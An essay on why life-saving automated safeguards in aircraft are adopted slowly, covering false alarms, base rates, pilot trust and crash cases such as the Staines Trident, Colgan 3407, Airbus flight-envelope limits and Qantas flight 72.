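# Why life-saving automated safeguards are adopted slowly, and what speeds their acceptance

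## What an automated safeguard is and how false alarms affect its use

An automated safeguard is a system that monitors for a specific danger and either warns the user or acts by itself to prevent it. A smoke alarm is a simple example, and aircraft carry several more elaborate ones. Some warn the crew of a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Others detect nearby aircraft or the ground, and a few briefly take the controls to avoid a crash. Airlines and air forces installed some of these devices within a few years of a crash but took three decades to install others, even though the accidents they are designed to prevent often kill everyone on board. Developers of AI systems now build comparable controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests and prompts that ask a person to approve a program's next action.

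Cost and law explain part of the differences in adoption speed, and false alarms explain another part. When a danger is rare, nearly all of a safeguard's alarms can be false even if it is correct on 99.9% of flights, and people who work with it learn to doubt it.

### Warning and intervention

A warning system alerts a person to a problem or indicates what to do, but leaves the action to them. An intervening system acts by itself, temporarily overriding the person or program in control. In a car, a beep when the driver drifts out of lane is a warning, and automatic emergency braking is an intervention.

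A warning prevents an accident only if somebody notices it, understands it and responds correctly in time, whereas a system that intervenes automatically doesn't depend on any of these steps. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists how a warning can fail in a fighter jet: the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented, may not recognise the warning, or may fly the wrong escape manoeuvre.

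A mistaken intervention is more serious than a mistaken warning, though. The warning distracts the crew somewhat, whereas the intervention moves the aircraft when nobody wants it moved, possibly close to the ground or to other traffic. Lyons and colleagues also raise the possibility that pilots who believe the system will always save them will fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool.

### Misses, false alarms and nuisance alarms

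A miss occurs when a safeguard does not detect or act on a real danger. A false alarm is an alarm or intervention when the condition the system is built to detect is absent, as when a broken sensor reports a stall in normal flight. False alarms are easily confused with nuisance alarms, which follow the system's rules correctly but which the user does not need. An example is a terrain warning when the pilot can see the hill and is already turning away from it.

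*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a conference paper on air traffic control, makes the same distinction. It describes nuisance alarms as correct according to the system's settings but continuing because the software has not detected what the controller is already doing to solve the problem. A better sensor or a cross-check between sensors can prevent false alarms but not nuisance alarms, which require different rules or better information about the user's intentions. The two feel much the same to the person being interrupted, and laboratory studies commonly count any alarm without a real danger behind it as false.

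Designers cannot eliminate both false alarms and missed emergencies by adjusting when an alarm sounds. Suppose a device estimates how likely an aircraft is to hit the ground and sounds an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. The estimate is imperfect because sensors err and because the pilot may be about to turn. With a high threshold, the device gives few unneeded alarms but misses some emergencies or catches them too late. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also sets off more alarms on harmless flights that briefly looked dangerous. As long as harmless and dangerous flights overlap in what the device measures, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

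In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a cockpit traffic display with an alert meant to warn them if any of 80 passing aircraft would come too close. At the higher of two thresholds, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduced misses to 4 but raised false alarms to 16, adding one false alarm for each extra detection.

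Better information can reduce both errors at once. One way to get it is to wait, because a predicted collision becomes more certain as it gets closer. But waiting uses up the time needed to escape, so designers of automatic ground collision avoidance measured a "nuisance budget", the interval between when a pilot would no longer consider an intervention too early and when it would be too late for the aircraft to avoid the ground.

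Most designers accept more false alarms to reduce misses, on the reasonable view that a miss does more harm. Current airport scanners for cabin baggage, for example, detect 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). Hardly any passengers carry a bomb, so nearly all the alarms at a real checkpoint are false.

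### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

The scanner's problem comes from the base rate, which is how often the real danger occurs among all the situations the safeguard watches. In a much-cited review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) blamed false alarms for much of people's neglect of automated aids. They traced many of those alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

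An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 meets a real emergency, that a device detects 99% of emergencies, and that it gives one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary flights. Over 100,000 flights it will give 0.99 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones. Only about 1 alarm in 102 is real. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of emergencies detected and *f* the share of ordinary flights with a false alarm, then

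share of alarms that are real = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* and *h* held fixed, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| False alarms (illustrative) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 flights | about 1% (1 in 102) |
| 1 per 10,000 flights | about 9% |
| 1 per 100,000 flights | about 50% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 flights | about 91% |

Improving detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the device in the top row caught every emergency instead of 99% of them, that share would go from 1 in 102 to 1 in 101. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to roughly the base rate of the danger. Overall accuracy is a poor guide too, since the device in the top row gives the right answer on 99.9% of flights even though most of its alarms are false.

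A pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years would get about 15 false alarms from that device and have about an 86% chance of never meeting a real emergency. Most pilots would therefore retire able to say truthfully that every alarm they had heard was false. The lives the device saved would show up in fleet statistics, and a few crews would remember them.

Obeying every alarm is still the better policy when it means only a brief, safe climb, because a crash is plainly worse than about a hundred needless climbs. The decision is harder when the escape manoeuvre carries its own risk, or when crews have time to check first. It is also hard to be persuaded by this calculation on the fifteenth false alarm.

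### Trust, misuse and disuse

Researchers usually discuss this reaction in terms of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Too much trust leads to misuse, which means relying on automation more than it deserves. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, in which people ignore, switch off or refuse a system that would have helped. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

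On this account, the aim is accurate trust, which does not always mean more trust. A pilot's trust should change when the system gets better or worse, and it should be specific to each function and situation. A crew could sensibly trust a terrain warning over flat country and doubt it near an airport missing from the system's map. A pilot who considers every cockpit alarm unreliable no longer makes these distinctions, even if their average level of trust is about right.

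Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. High workload or lack of time can make people's reliance on a device differ from their trust in it, and Huegli and colleagues note that people's stated trust does not always correlate strongly with their responses to alarms. A survey in which pilots say they trust a device is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when it goes off.

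### What experiments have found

Studies of how people respond to alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed hazards should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates in four groups. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately awkward gauge, and pressed a key when its reading left a permitted range. These "failures" occurred in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials, so 56% of its alarms were real. The last group's aid never gave a false alarm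 but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, its users responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as users of the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Users of the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the harm was mostly delay, which Dixon and colleagues attribute to people double-checking the gauge before acting. Across all trials, this group took 1.91 seconds, compared with 0.82 seconds for the group with no aid.

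False alarms also hurt performance in a way the simple theory does not predict. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet their joystick performance during silent periods was worse than that of people with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. People with the miss-prone aid also watched the gauge more, but this helped them catch 95% of the failures the aid missed. The experiment had about eight people in each group and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it would be in a cockpit.

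The traffic-display experiment had more encouraging results. Wickens and Colcombe compared two groups of 12 student pilots, one at each threshold. The group with more false alarms and fewer misses was much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a sensitivity score of 3.38 against 1.89) and also did better on a simulated flying task. Wickens and Colcombe report in their abstract that compliance fell as false alarms increased, but their measurements only partly support this. Average response time did not differ significantly between the groups, and a delay of about a second appeared only under some conditions. The researchers could not fully explain the improvement in accuracy. They also cautioned against assuming the same benefit where far fewer alerts are real, since about 70% were real even at their lower threshold.

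The share of alarms that are real appears to affect how people respond to them. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies, from a search covering 1996 to mid-2021, in which people worked on two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were real, the rate at which people acted on an alarm without checking rose by about seven points, and the rate of checking fell by about five. People mostly checked first until about 70% of alarms were real, and mostly acted at once above that level. The 70% figure is rough because the trend for checking rests on 21 data points from only three of the studies. The meta-analysis also does not settle whether false alarms do more harm than misses. People adjusted about as strongly to unreliable silences as to unreliable alarms, with no significant difference.

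Taken at face value, the 70% standard is very hard to meet when the danger is rare. To meet it, the illustrative device above could give no more than one false alarm in about 236,000 flights. Checking an alarm before acting on it is also different in the air, because it may take as long as the escape itself. Dangers were far more frequent in the laboratory tasks than they are in a cockpit, and the stakes were much lower.

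Pilots may be more willing to keep using a flawed device when the stakes are higher. In the 1998 report *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman put US Air Force F-16 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator with a missile warning sensor set to one of three false alarm rates. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less, reacted more slowly, and were hit by more missiles. They also chose a lower level of automation. But even pilots who expressed little trust preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the difficulty and danger of doing the task without it.

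### Four stages of adoption

That result is one reason to be careful with the word "adoption", which can mean any of four things:

1. The device works, meaning that it detects the danger and its warning or manoeuvre comes early enough to prevent the accident.
2. Manufacturers, airlines or air forces fit it to their aircraft.
3. Crews leave it switched on.
4. Crews follow its instructions or, with an intervening system, let it finish the manoeuvre without fighting it.

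Each cockpit case below traces a safeguard through these stages, because different people control each stage and a device can pass one and fail the next. Engineers largely determine whether the device works. Installation depends on buyers and regulators, and can be forced by a mandate, which is a law or rule that requires operators to install a safeguard by a set date. A mandate has much less influence on what a pilot decides in the three seconds after an alarm.

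Losses at each stage also compound. Suppose a device would prevent 99% of a certain kind of crash if it were always used, but only 80% of aircraft have it, crews leave it on for 90% of flights, and they obey it 80% of the time. If those figures are independent, it prevents about 57% of the crashes. The numbers are again only illustrative, but they show how a device can perform very well in tests and still prevent disappointingly few accidents in service. False alarms do their most direct damage in the last two stages, when crews decide whether to leave the device on and whether to obey it.

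## Stick pushers: stall protection that crews switched off

A stick pusher forces the pilots' control column forward to lower the nose when an aircraft is about to stall. British regulators insisted on it for a new generation of jets soon after seven people died testing one of the jets in October 1963. Crews took longer to rely on it. In June 1972 the crew of a British European Airways (BEA) Trident disabled their pusher after it had correctly operated three times, and all 118 people on board died.

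### Stalls and deep stalls

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack, which British engineers of the 1960s usually called "incidence". Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond that value the wing stalls, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and much of the lift disappears. Pilots often associate stalls with flying too slowly, because a slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay up. An aircraft can also stall without slowing down, because the critical angle changes when the crew extend or retract movable parts of the wing.

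Older airliners had a natural defence against stalls. According to AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the causes and circumstances* (1973), the official account of the Trident crash, disturbed air usually shook them as they approached a stall. If the pilot did nothing, the nose dropped sharply, which reduced the angle of attack and began the recovery.

Jet designers lost much of this protection in the search for efficiency, as Lee Smith, a corporate pilot, explains in Flying's *Deep Stall Aerodynamics*. A swept wing tends to stall first at the tips, so the disturbed air misses the tail and the pilot feels no shaking. The centre of lift also moves far forward, which raises the nose and deepens the stall. Many of the new jets had engines at the rear and a T-tail, with the horizontal surfaces on top of the fin. At a very high angle of attack, the turbulent wake of the wing and engines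 covers that tail. The elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to lower the nose, then has little effect. In this condition, called a deep stall or "superstall", the aircraft sinks in a roughly level attitude and the crew may be unable to recover.

### How the shaker and the pusher work

The Trident had two devices to replace what its designers had removed. The stick shaker was a warning system and the stick pusher an intervening one. They worked as follows:

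1. Two probes, one on each side of the fuselage, measured the angle of attack.
2. The system compared the readings with limits that depended on the position of the flaps and other movable surfaces. It acted earlier if the nose was rising quickly, so that the aircraft would not overshoot into a stall.
3. Several degrees before the stall, an electric motor vibrated both control columns. The pilot was supposed to lower the nose at once.
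4. If the angle kept increasing, a compressed-air ram pushed the columns forward with considerable force just before the true stall.
5. The push stopped once the angle had fallen. The pilot then had to fly the rest of the recovery, or the angle would rise again and the cycle would repeat.

A lever beside the captain disabled the pusher in case it malfunctioned. Pilots called this "dumping" the system.

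Either probe could trigger the shaker, but the pusher needed both. Some invented numbers show what this achieves. Suppose each probe wrongly indicates a stall on one flight in 1,000, and the two fail independently. The shaker will then give a false alarm on about one flight in 500, but the pusher on only one in a million. The cost is a higher risk of a miss. If each probe also fails to register one real stall in 1,000, the pusher will miss about one in 500, while the shaker will miss one in a million. SKYbrary's *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)* (2025) describes the same priority in current designs, where two computers must agree before a push because failing to push is preferable to pushing by mistake. (Boeing's MCAS software, which comes up in the next section, acted on a single sensor.)

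### From the One-Eleven to the Boeing 727

Test pilots had encountered the deep stall about ten years earlier in the Gloster Javelin, a British fighter, but engineers understood little about it. On 22 October 1963 the prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a short-haul airliner with a T-tail, took off from Wisley in southern England for stall tests. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew completed four stalls with the flaps up, then lowered the flaps and began a fifth at between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. The elevators responded at first, but then floated to the fully up position although the crew pushed hard on the column. The aircraft fell almost level at about 180 feet per second. At one point the crew applied full power, which only pitched the nose up. All seven on board died.

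According to a contributor to the pilots' forum thread *One-Eleven crashes*, the manufacturer fitted a stick pusher and fully powered elevators, and changed the leading edge of the wing. The Trident, another British T-tailed jet, was certified in February 1964, only four months after the accident, so its designers had probably started work on stall protection before the accident. Aviation Safety Network records that a Trident was also lost during stall tests, on 3 June 1966.

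David Davies, usually known as D. P. Davies, did the most to make pushers a condition of approval. From 1949 to 1982 he was chief test pilot of the Air Registration Board (ARB), which approved aircraft for the British register, and then of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which absorbed it in 1972. An obituary in *The Times*, reproduced in the forum thread *Thoughts of a Test Pilot* (2004), described his job as flying a new aircraft as well as the best test pilot and as badly as an airline pilot on a bad day. He had pushers fitted to the One-Eleven and the Trident. He then insisted on them for British-registered Boeing 727s, to protect what Flight International called "the average airline pilot", and Boeing agreed.

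Dan-Air, a charter company, became the first British airline to operate the 727 after buying three second-hand from Japan Air Lines in 1972. According to Jet Back In Time's *Dan Air’s Trijet’s* (2023), the airline held many meetings with officials to argue that the modifications the officials wanted were unnecessary. It lost, and the aircraft entered service in April 1973 with shakers and pushers. Airways estimates that the stall protection cost £100,000 per aircraft, while Jet Back In Time gives £1 million per aircraft for a longer list of changes, many of which Davies had demanded. The figures may differ because they cover different work.

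The requirement seems not to have outlasted Davies's career. In the forum thread *B747-400 no stick pusher*, a contributor recalls that Dan-Air removed the device soon after Davies retired, and that pilots there nicknamed him "Dai the Push". In *Interviews with D P Davies on certificating aircraft*, another thread, a listener reports that Davies blamed non-pilot colleagues for reversing his decision. These are recollections, but they are consistent with the CAA's *CAP 747 Mandatory Requirements for Airworthiness* (2021), which has only one additional requirement for the 727, a warning that compares the two main attitude indicators.

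### Why adoption was quick

Davies effectively had a veto. An airliner without British approval could not join a British fleet, so neither Boeing nor Dan-Air could outlast him by delaying. He was a champion, someone who keeps a safeguard's adoption going despite indifference or opposition, and he also had the authority to enforce his view.

The One-Eleven crash had made the hazard hard to dispute. Investigators reconstructed the final stall from flight recorders and radio calls, and the same aerodynamics threatened other aircraft with the same layout. Even so, airlines elsewhere flew 727s without pushers, and the contributor who remembered "Dai the Push" objected that nobody had managed to deep-stall a 727 in airline service. Regulators reached different decisions about the same type of aircraft, which suggests that the British veto mattered a great deal.

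It also helped that the One-Eleven and Trident were new, so their manufacturers could build in the pusher before airlines had large fleets to withdraw from service. Dan-Air's second-hand 727s had to be retrofitted, but there were only three at first, and they were already going to a Boeing plant for extra fuel tanks, an additional exit and new instruments.

None of this required airline pilots to trust the device.

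### The Trident crash at Staines

On 18 June 1972 a BEA Trident with the registration G-ARPI left London Heathrow for Brussels in rain and turbulence. Captain Stanley Key was probably flying, with two second officers, Jeremy Keighley and Simon Ticehurst. Flight recorders captured the next two and a half minutes:

| Seconds after brake release | Event |
|---|---|
| 63 | The crew engage the autopilot at 170 knots, 7 knots below the target speed |
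| 93 | The crew begin retracting the flaps and reducing power to limit noise |
| 105 | Speed falls to 157 knots, 20 knots below the target |
| 114 | Someone moves the droop lever to "up" at 162 knots and 1,772 feet |
| 116 | The pusher operates and the autopilot disconnects |
| 124 | The pusher operates a second time |
| 127 | The pusher operates a third time |
| 128 | Someone pulls the override lever |
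| 150 | The aircraft hits a field near Staines |

The "droops" were movable front edges of the wing that helped the Trident fly slowly. Crews were supposed to leave them extended until 225 knots, but someone retracted them about 60 knots too early, which raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots. The change in the wing's shape brought it to the edge of a stall, while the airspeed and attitude still looked reasonable to a pilot who did not know the droops had been retracted.

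An amber light for the droops and a flashing caution light came on within about a second and a half of the lever's movement. The shaker started about a second later, and the pusher half a second after that, at almost the same time as the autopilot's disconnect alarm. When members of the inquiry tried the sequence in a simulator, the pilot flying missed the visual warnings despite knowing what was coming, because the moving column, the airspeed and the aircraft's attitude took all their attention.

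In training, BEA's pilots reduced speed gradually, felt the shaker, kept slowing, and then felt the pusher, so they had learned to expect a gap between the two. Nobody had shown them that retracting the droops too early could set off both almost at once. No airline was then teaching pilots about this kind of stall.

The crew could still have saved the aircraft by extending the droops again before disabling the pusher, or by holding the column forward after a push. They had time to recover even immediately after pulling the override. In principle they could also have left the pusher alone until the aircraft reached 200 knots, although the inquiry thought no crew would do this. It concluded that, given what these pilots knew, their decision to disable the pusher "was inevitable".

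### False activations and pilots' attitudes

The pusher's record was much better than that decision might suggest. The inquiry counted ten activations on BEA Tridents between 1965 and 1973. One happened on the ground and another at 60 knots during a take-off run. Of the eight in flight, four were certainly genuine, including the one at Staines, a fifth very likely was, and three were false. Two of the false pushes happened on the same aircraft in February 1966 and the third came after Staines, so the pusher had given no false push in flight for more than six years before the crash.

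The shaker went off much more often. Reported activations fell from 1.7 per 1,000 flying hours in 1966 to 0.65 in 1972, when the rate was about one every three years for a typical pilot. Nearly all the reports came from captains who believed the warning was false, but two pilots realised only while giving evidence that their "false" warnings had probably been genuine. Crews who mistake a real warning for a false one trust the device less, even though it worked correctly.

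Some of the crews' distrust of the shaker may have carried over to the pusher. Until 1966, BEA told crews who suspected a false shake to pull the override lever, which disabled both devices. A modification that year added indicators showing which side of the shaker had operated, so that crews could isolate one side and keep the pusher. But the inquiry doubted that pilots knew enough about the difference between the two designs. The case illustrates Lee and See's argument that trust should be specific to each function.

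Evidence about pilots' attitudes was contradictory. Childs, an experienced Trident captain, had regularly asked his co-pilots what they would do if the stall warning operated. More than half said they would pull the override as soon as they felt the shaker, and less than a quarter suggested any action against a stall. He thought they remembered early malfunctions and feared that a false push could drive the aircraft into the ground. He raised his concerns with four BEA managers and a government inspector, with no effect. After the crash, however, BEA questioned 21 captains who had seen co-pilots respond to actual warnings, and all 21 were satisfied with the response.

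The inquiry could not explain the discrepancy. Co-pilots may have thought Childs was testing them on malfunctions, and the captains may have answered differently because of the crash. The inquiry rejected the suggestion that most pilots would have overridden the pusher immediately, and noted that the Staines crew did so only after three pushes.

A near-accident two years earlier shows how a sensible crew could reach the same decision. On 8 May 1970, the stick pusher on a Trident bound for Naples activated twice after someone had retracted the slats, that model's equivalent of droops. The captain could see the ground, thought the speed and attitude looked safe, and concluded that the warning was false. His co-pilot was turning to pull the override when he noticed the slat gauge and extended the slats again. The co-pilot told the inquiry that if the pusher repeatedly activates for no apparent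 reason, "after a certain period of time you will assume that it is false".

BEA missed a chance to use the incident to warn other pilots. The airline closed the case after its engineers found no mechanical fault. The captain's report had not mentioned the second push or the plan to disable the system. In an August 1970 memo, Captain Lowden, BEA's general manager of flight operations, asked whether training or the lever's lock should change, but the memo led to no changes. The government's flight safety department classed the event as a mechanical defect and the ARB considered it a human error, so neither acted.

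### What the inquiry left open and what it recommended

The Trident carried no cockpit voice recorder, so the inquiry could not establish who moved the droop lever, who pulled the override, or what the pilots said. It considered Key the "least unlikely" person to have moved the droop lever, perhaps mistaking it for the flap lever. Key's post-mortem had found severe heart disease and a recent tear in the lining of a coronary artery. Doctors disagreed about how badly this would have affected him, but the inquiry inferred that he was in pain and not thinking clearly. The flight data recorder shows that someone disabled the stick pusher one second after its third push, but not why. It is reasonable to infer that they distrusted it.

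The inquiry recommended a lock to prevent the original mistake, retracting the droops at too low a speed. It also recommended teaching pilots how a change in the wing's shape can cause a stall, when the stick shaker and stick pusher may operate almost together, and how the two devices differ. This training would give pilots a reason to believe the pusher. Other recommendations included cockpit voice recorders on large airliners, more flight-deck experience for new co-pilots, and greater authority for BEA's air safety office. The inquiry did not recommend removing the override lever.

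### Colgan Air 3407 and pusher training

Thirty-seven years later, a captain physically resisted a stick pusher. His aircraft, a Colgan Air Bombardier DHC-8-400 twin-engined turboprop, crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground, according to Defense Daily's *Crew errors led to fatal Colgan Air crash*.

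According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the first warning came before the aircraft was in danger. The shaker started about 20 knots above the actual stalling speed of 111 knots. The crew had left on a switch, meant for icing conditions, that makes the shaker operate at a higher speed, but their approach speed did not allow for it. The shaker worked as designed, so this was closer to a nuisance alarm than a false one. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled it up to 18 degrees, which caused a full stall. He also pulled against the pusher when it operated.

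The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), attributed the captain's response to startle and confusion, and found that he did not recognise the push as a proper step in recovering from a stall. He may not have understood what the device was doing. There is no sign that he had judged it unreliable, as the Staines crew may have done. According to Wings' *Evidence pins crash on pilot errors*, investigators said that 75% of pilots who had experienced a pusher in training also pulled back, even though they knew to expect a stall.

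Airline training had probably made this more likely. Pilots practised recovering from the approach to a stall, and instructors expected them to lose as little height as possible. The NTSB pointed out that this standard is inappropriate once the wing has stalled, because the pilot must then push the nose down. Practising this way gives pilots a reason to resist a device that makes the aircraft lose height. The exercises also lacked surprise, did not involve the autopilot disconnecting, and stopped short of a full stall.

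The NTSB recommended that the FAA require simulator training with the pusher for pilots of all airline aircraft that have one, replacing a recommendation the board had made in 2007, before the Colgan crash. Manufacturers including Airbus, Boeing and Bombardier worked with the FAA on a standard recovery procedure. *Rebuilding Stall Defenses*, a November 2010 article on the FAA's website, describes the procedure as reducing the angle of attack immediately, whatever the situation. An FAA rule of November 2013 required airlines to give pilots guided practice in recovering from full stalls and pusher activations. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, ten years after the crash and 46 years after the Staines inquiry had asked for better teaching about the pusher on the Trident.

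## Computers that overrule the pilot: Airbus flight limits and Boeing's MCAS

A pilot who disagrees with a stick pusher can pull against it, as the Colgan captain did. On the Airbus A320, which entered airline service in 1988, pilots normally can't override the stall protection. Even if they hold the stick fully back, the aircraft won't stall, because computers set how far the control surfaces move. Airlines bought the A320 in large numbers anyway, and its successors use the same limits.

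Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had another system that could move the nose by itself, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots did not resist it, since hardly any of them knew it existed. Within two years it had repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft that were in no danger of stalling, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

### How the A320 limits its pilots

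In older airliners, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The A320 is "fly-by-wire": the pilot moves a small sidestick, which sends an electrical signal to computers, and the computers move the surfaces. Every command passes through software, so the software can limit it. In normal operation it enforces three main limits:

- **Load.** The computers keep the force on the aircraft between −1 and 2.5 times its weight (2.5 g) with the flaps retracted, and between 0 and 2 g with them extended.
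- **Bank.** If the pilot rolls beyond 33 degrees and lets go, the aircraft returns to 33 degrees. Holding the stick fully to one side gives at most 67 degrees.
- **Angle of attack.** Above a set angle, the stick commands the angle of attack directly. Full back stick gives the highest angle the computers allow, which is just short of the stall. The engines also go to full power automatically.

The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift must equal the aircraft's weight, so the load in g is 1/cos(bank angle). A 60-degree bank requires 2 g and a 67-degree bank requires about 2.6 g, roughly the most the computers will allow. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to take 2.5 g without lasting damage and 1.5 times that, 3.75 g, without breaking.

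All this depends on sensors. The A320 has three sets of them for airspeed and angle of attack, and the computers reject a reading that differs from the other two. If each sensor were wrong on one flight in 1,000 and they failed independently, at least two of the three would be wrong on only about three flights in a million.

If the computers can no longer determine which sensor readings are valid, they switch to a reduced mode called "alternate law". They keep the load limit but drop the firm limits on bank and angle of attack, leaving the crew with an ordinary stall warning. This prevents faulty data from controlling the aircraft, but it also removes protection when the crew is already dealing with a fault. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the computers went to alternate law, and one of the pilots pulled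 the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the sea with 228 people on board. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured airspeed became too low to be treated as valid, then came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Comparing three sensors also fails if two of them break in the same way. In November 2008, a crew near Perpignan in southern France was checking an A320's low-speed protection before returning the aircraft to its owner. Water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors when workers washed the aircraft, and had frozen in flight. The two stuck sensors gave matching readings, so the computers rejected the one that worked. The protection never activated, and all seven people on board died.

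### Hard limits, soft limits and the pilots' objections

Boeing gave its own fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and later the 787, limits that pilots can override. Engineers call these limits "soft" and Airbus's "hard". When a 777 banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level. As the plane slows towards a stall, the control column becomes heavier and the pilot can no longer trim the nose up. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can still exceed either limit.

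Many pilots, and some of their unions, objected to hard limits because they thought the person responsible for the aircraft should have the final say. They argued that no designer can foresee every emergency, and that a crew about to hit a mountain should be free to overstress the aircraft. Their favourite example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet in February 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, which tore pieces off the tail, but everyone survived. With a 2.5 g limit, the aircraft might have hit the Pacific.

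French unions also objected that the A320 needed no flight engineer, so the argument about computers became mixed up with one about jobs. On 26 June 1988, an A320 flew into trees during a low, slow pass at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France, killing three of the 136 people on board. Investigators blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly and for adding power too late. The captain maintained that the aircraft had not responded properly.

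Airbus answered that there is little useful performance beyond the limits. Past the maximum angle of attack the wing stalls, and beyond 3.75 g the structure may fail, so the China Airlines crew had been lucky. A protected aircraft would also have been much less likely to roll over. Airbus also argued that hard limits let pilots use all the available performance. A pilot escaping from terrain can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. The landing of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River in January 2009 partly supported this argument. The NTSB found that the protection had allowed the captain to pull fully back without risking a stall, although the software also weakened the aircraft's response to his last attempt to raise the nose.

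I think Airbus's approach is better in ordinary emergencies, but its critics have a fair point about emergencies in which the computer is wrong.

The A320 also had a champion in Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter pilot who led Airbus's flight testing and then its engineering. But airlines wanted an efficient aircraft with a two-person crew, and the limits came with it, so Airbus didn't have to persuade them that the limits improved safety. Pilots could turn the limits off only by shutting down computers in flight.

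### What the accident statistics can show

Airbus sorts jets into four generations, the fourth being fly-by-wire aircraft with flight limits. According to the company's statistics page, *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last ten years.

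That is a large difference over a great many flights, and the limits very probably account for some of it. They can't account for all of it, because the two groups of aircraft differ in other ways. Fourth-generation jets are newer on average, with better displays and engines, and they may fly more often for airlines with good training and maintenance. The ten-year window also leaves out the Air France crash of 2009 and the crash of an AirAsia A320 in December 2014, which killed 162 people. Both aircraft stalled after their computers dropped to alternate law.

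The figures also don't settle the argument between hard and soft limits. Crikey points out that the fourth generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787 as well as every current Airbus. The 737 MAX doesn't have this kind of protection, so its two crashes are presumably counted among third-generation accidents, even though an automatic intervention was central to both.

### Qantas flight 72

The best-documented case of Airbus's limits acting when they shouldn't have is Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), traces the event to one of the aircraft's three air data units. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, this unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values, or "spikes", for every measurement it supplied. Two minutes later, the flight control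 computers pushed the nose down in response to a stall that wasn't happening.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reported that it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, and at first the aircraft didn't seem to respond. A milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) puts the number of injured at 119.

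The other two units were working correctly throughout, the ATSB found, so the obvious question is why the computers didn't outvote the bad one. They did have a filter, which worked like this:

1. The computers compared the angle-of-attack values from all three units.
2. If a value jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they went back to the live readings.
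4. If another spike was present at exactly that moment, it got through.

The designers had planned for a single spike and for a lasting unit failure, but not for two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. According to the final report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s.

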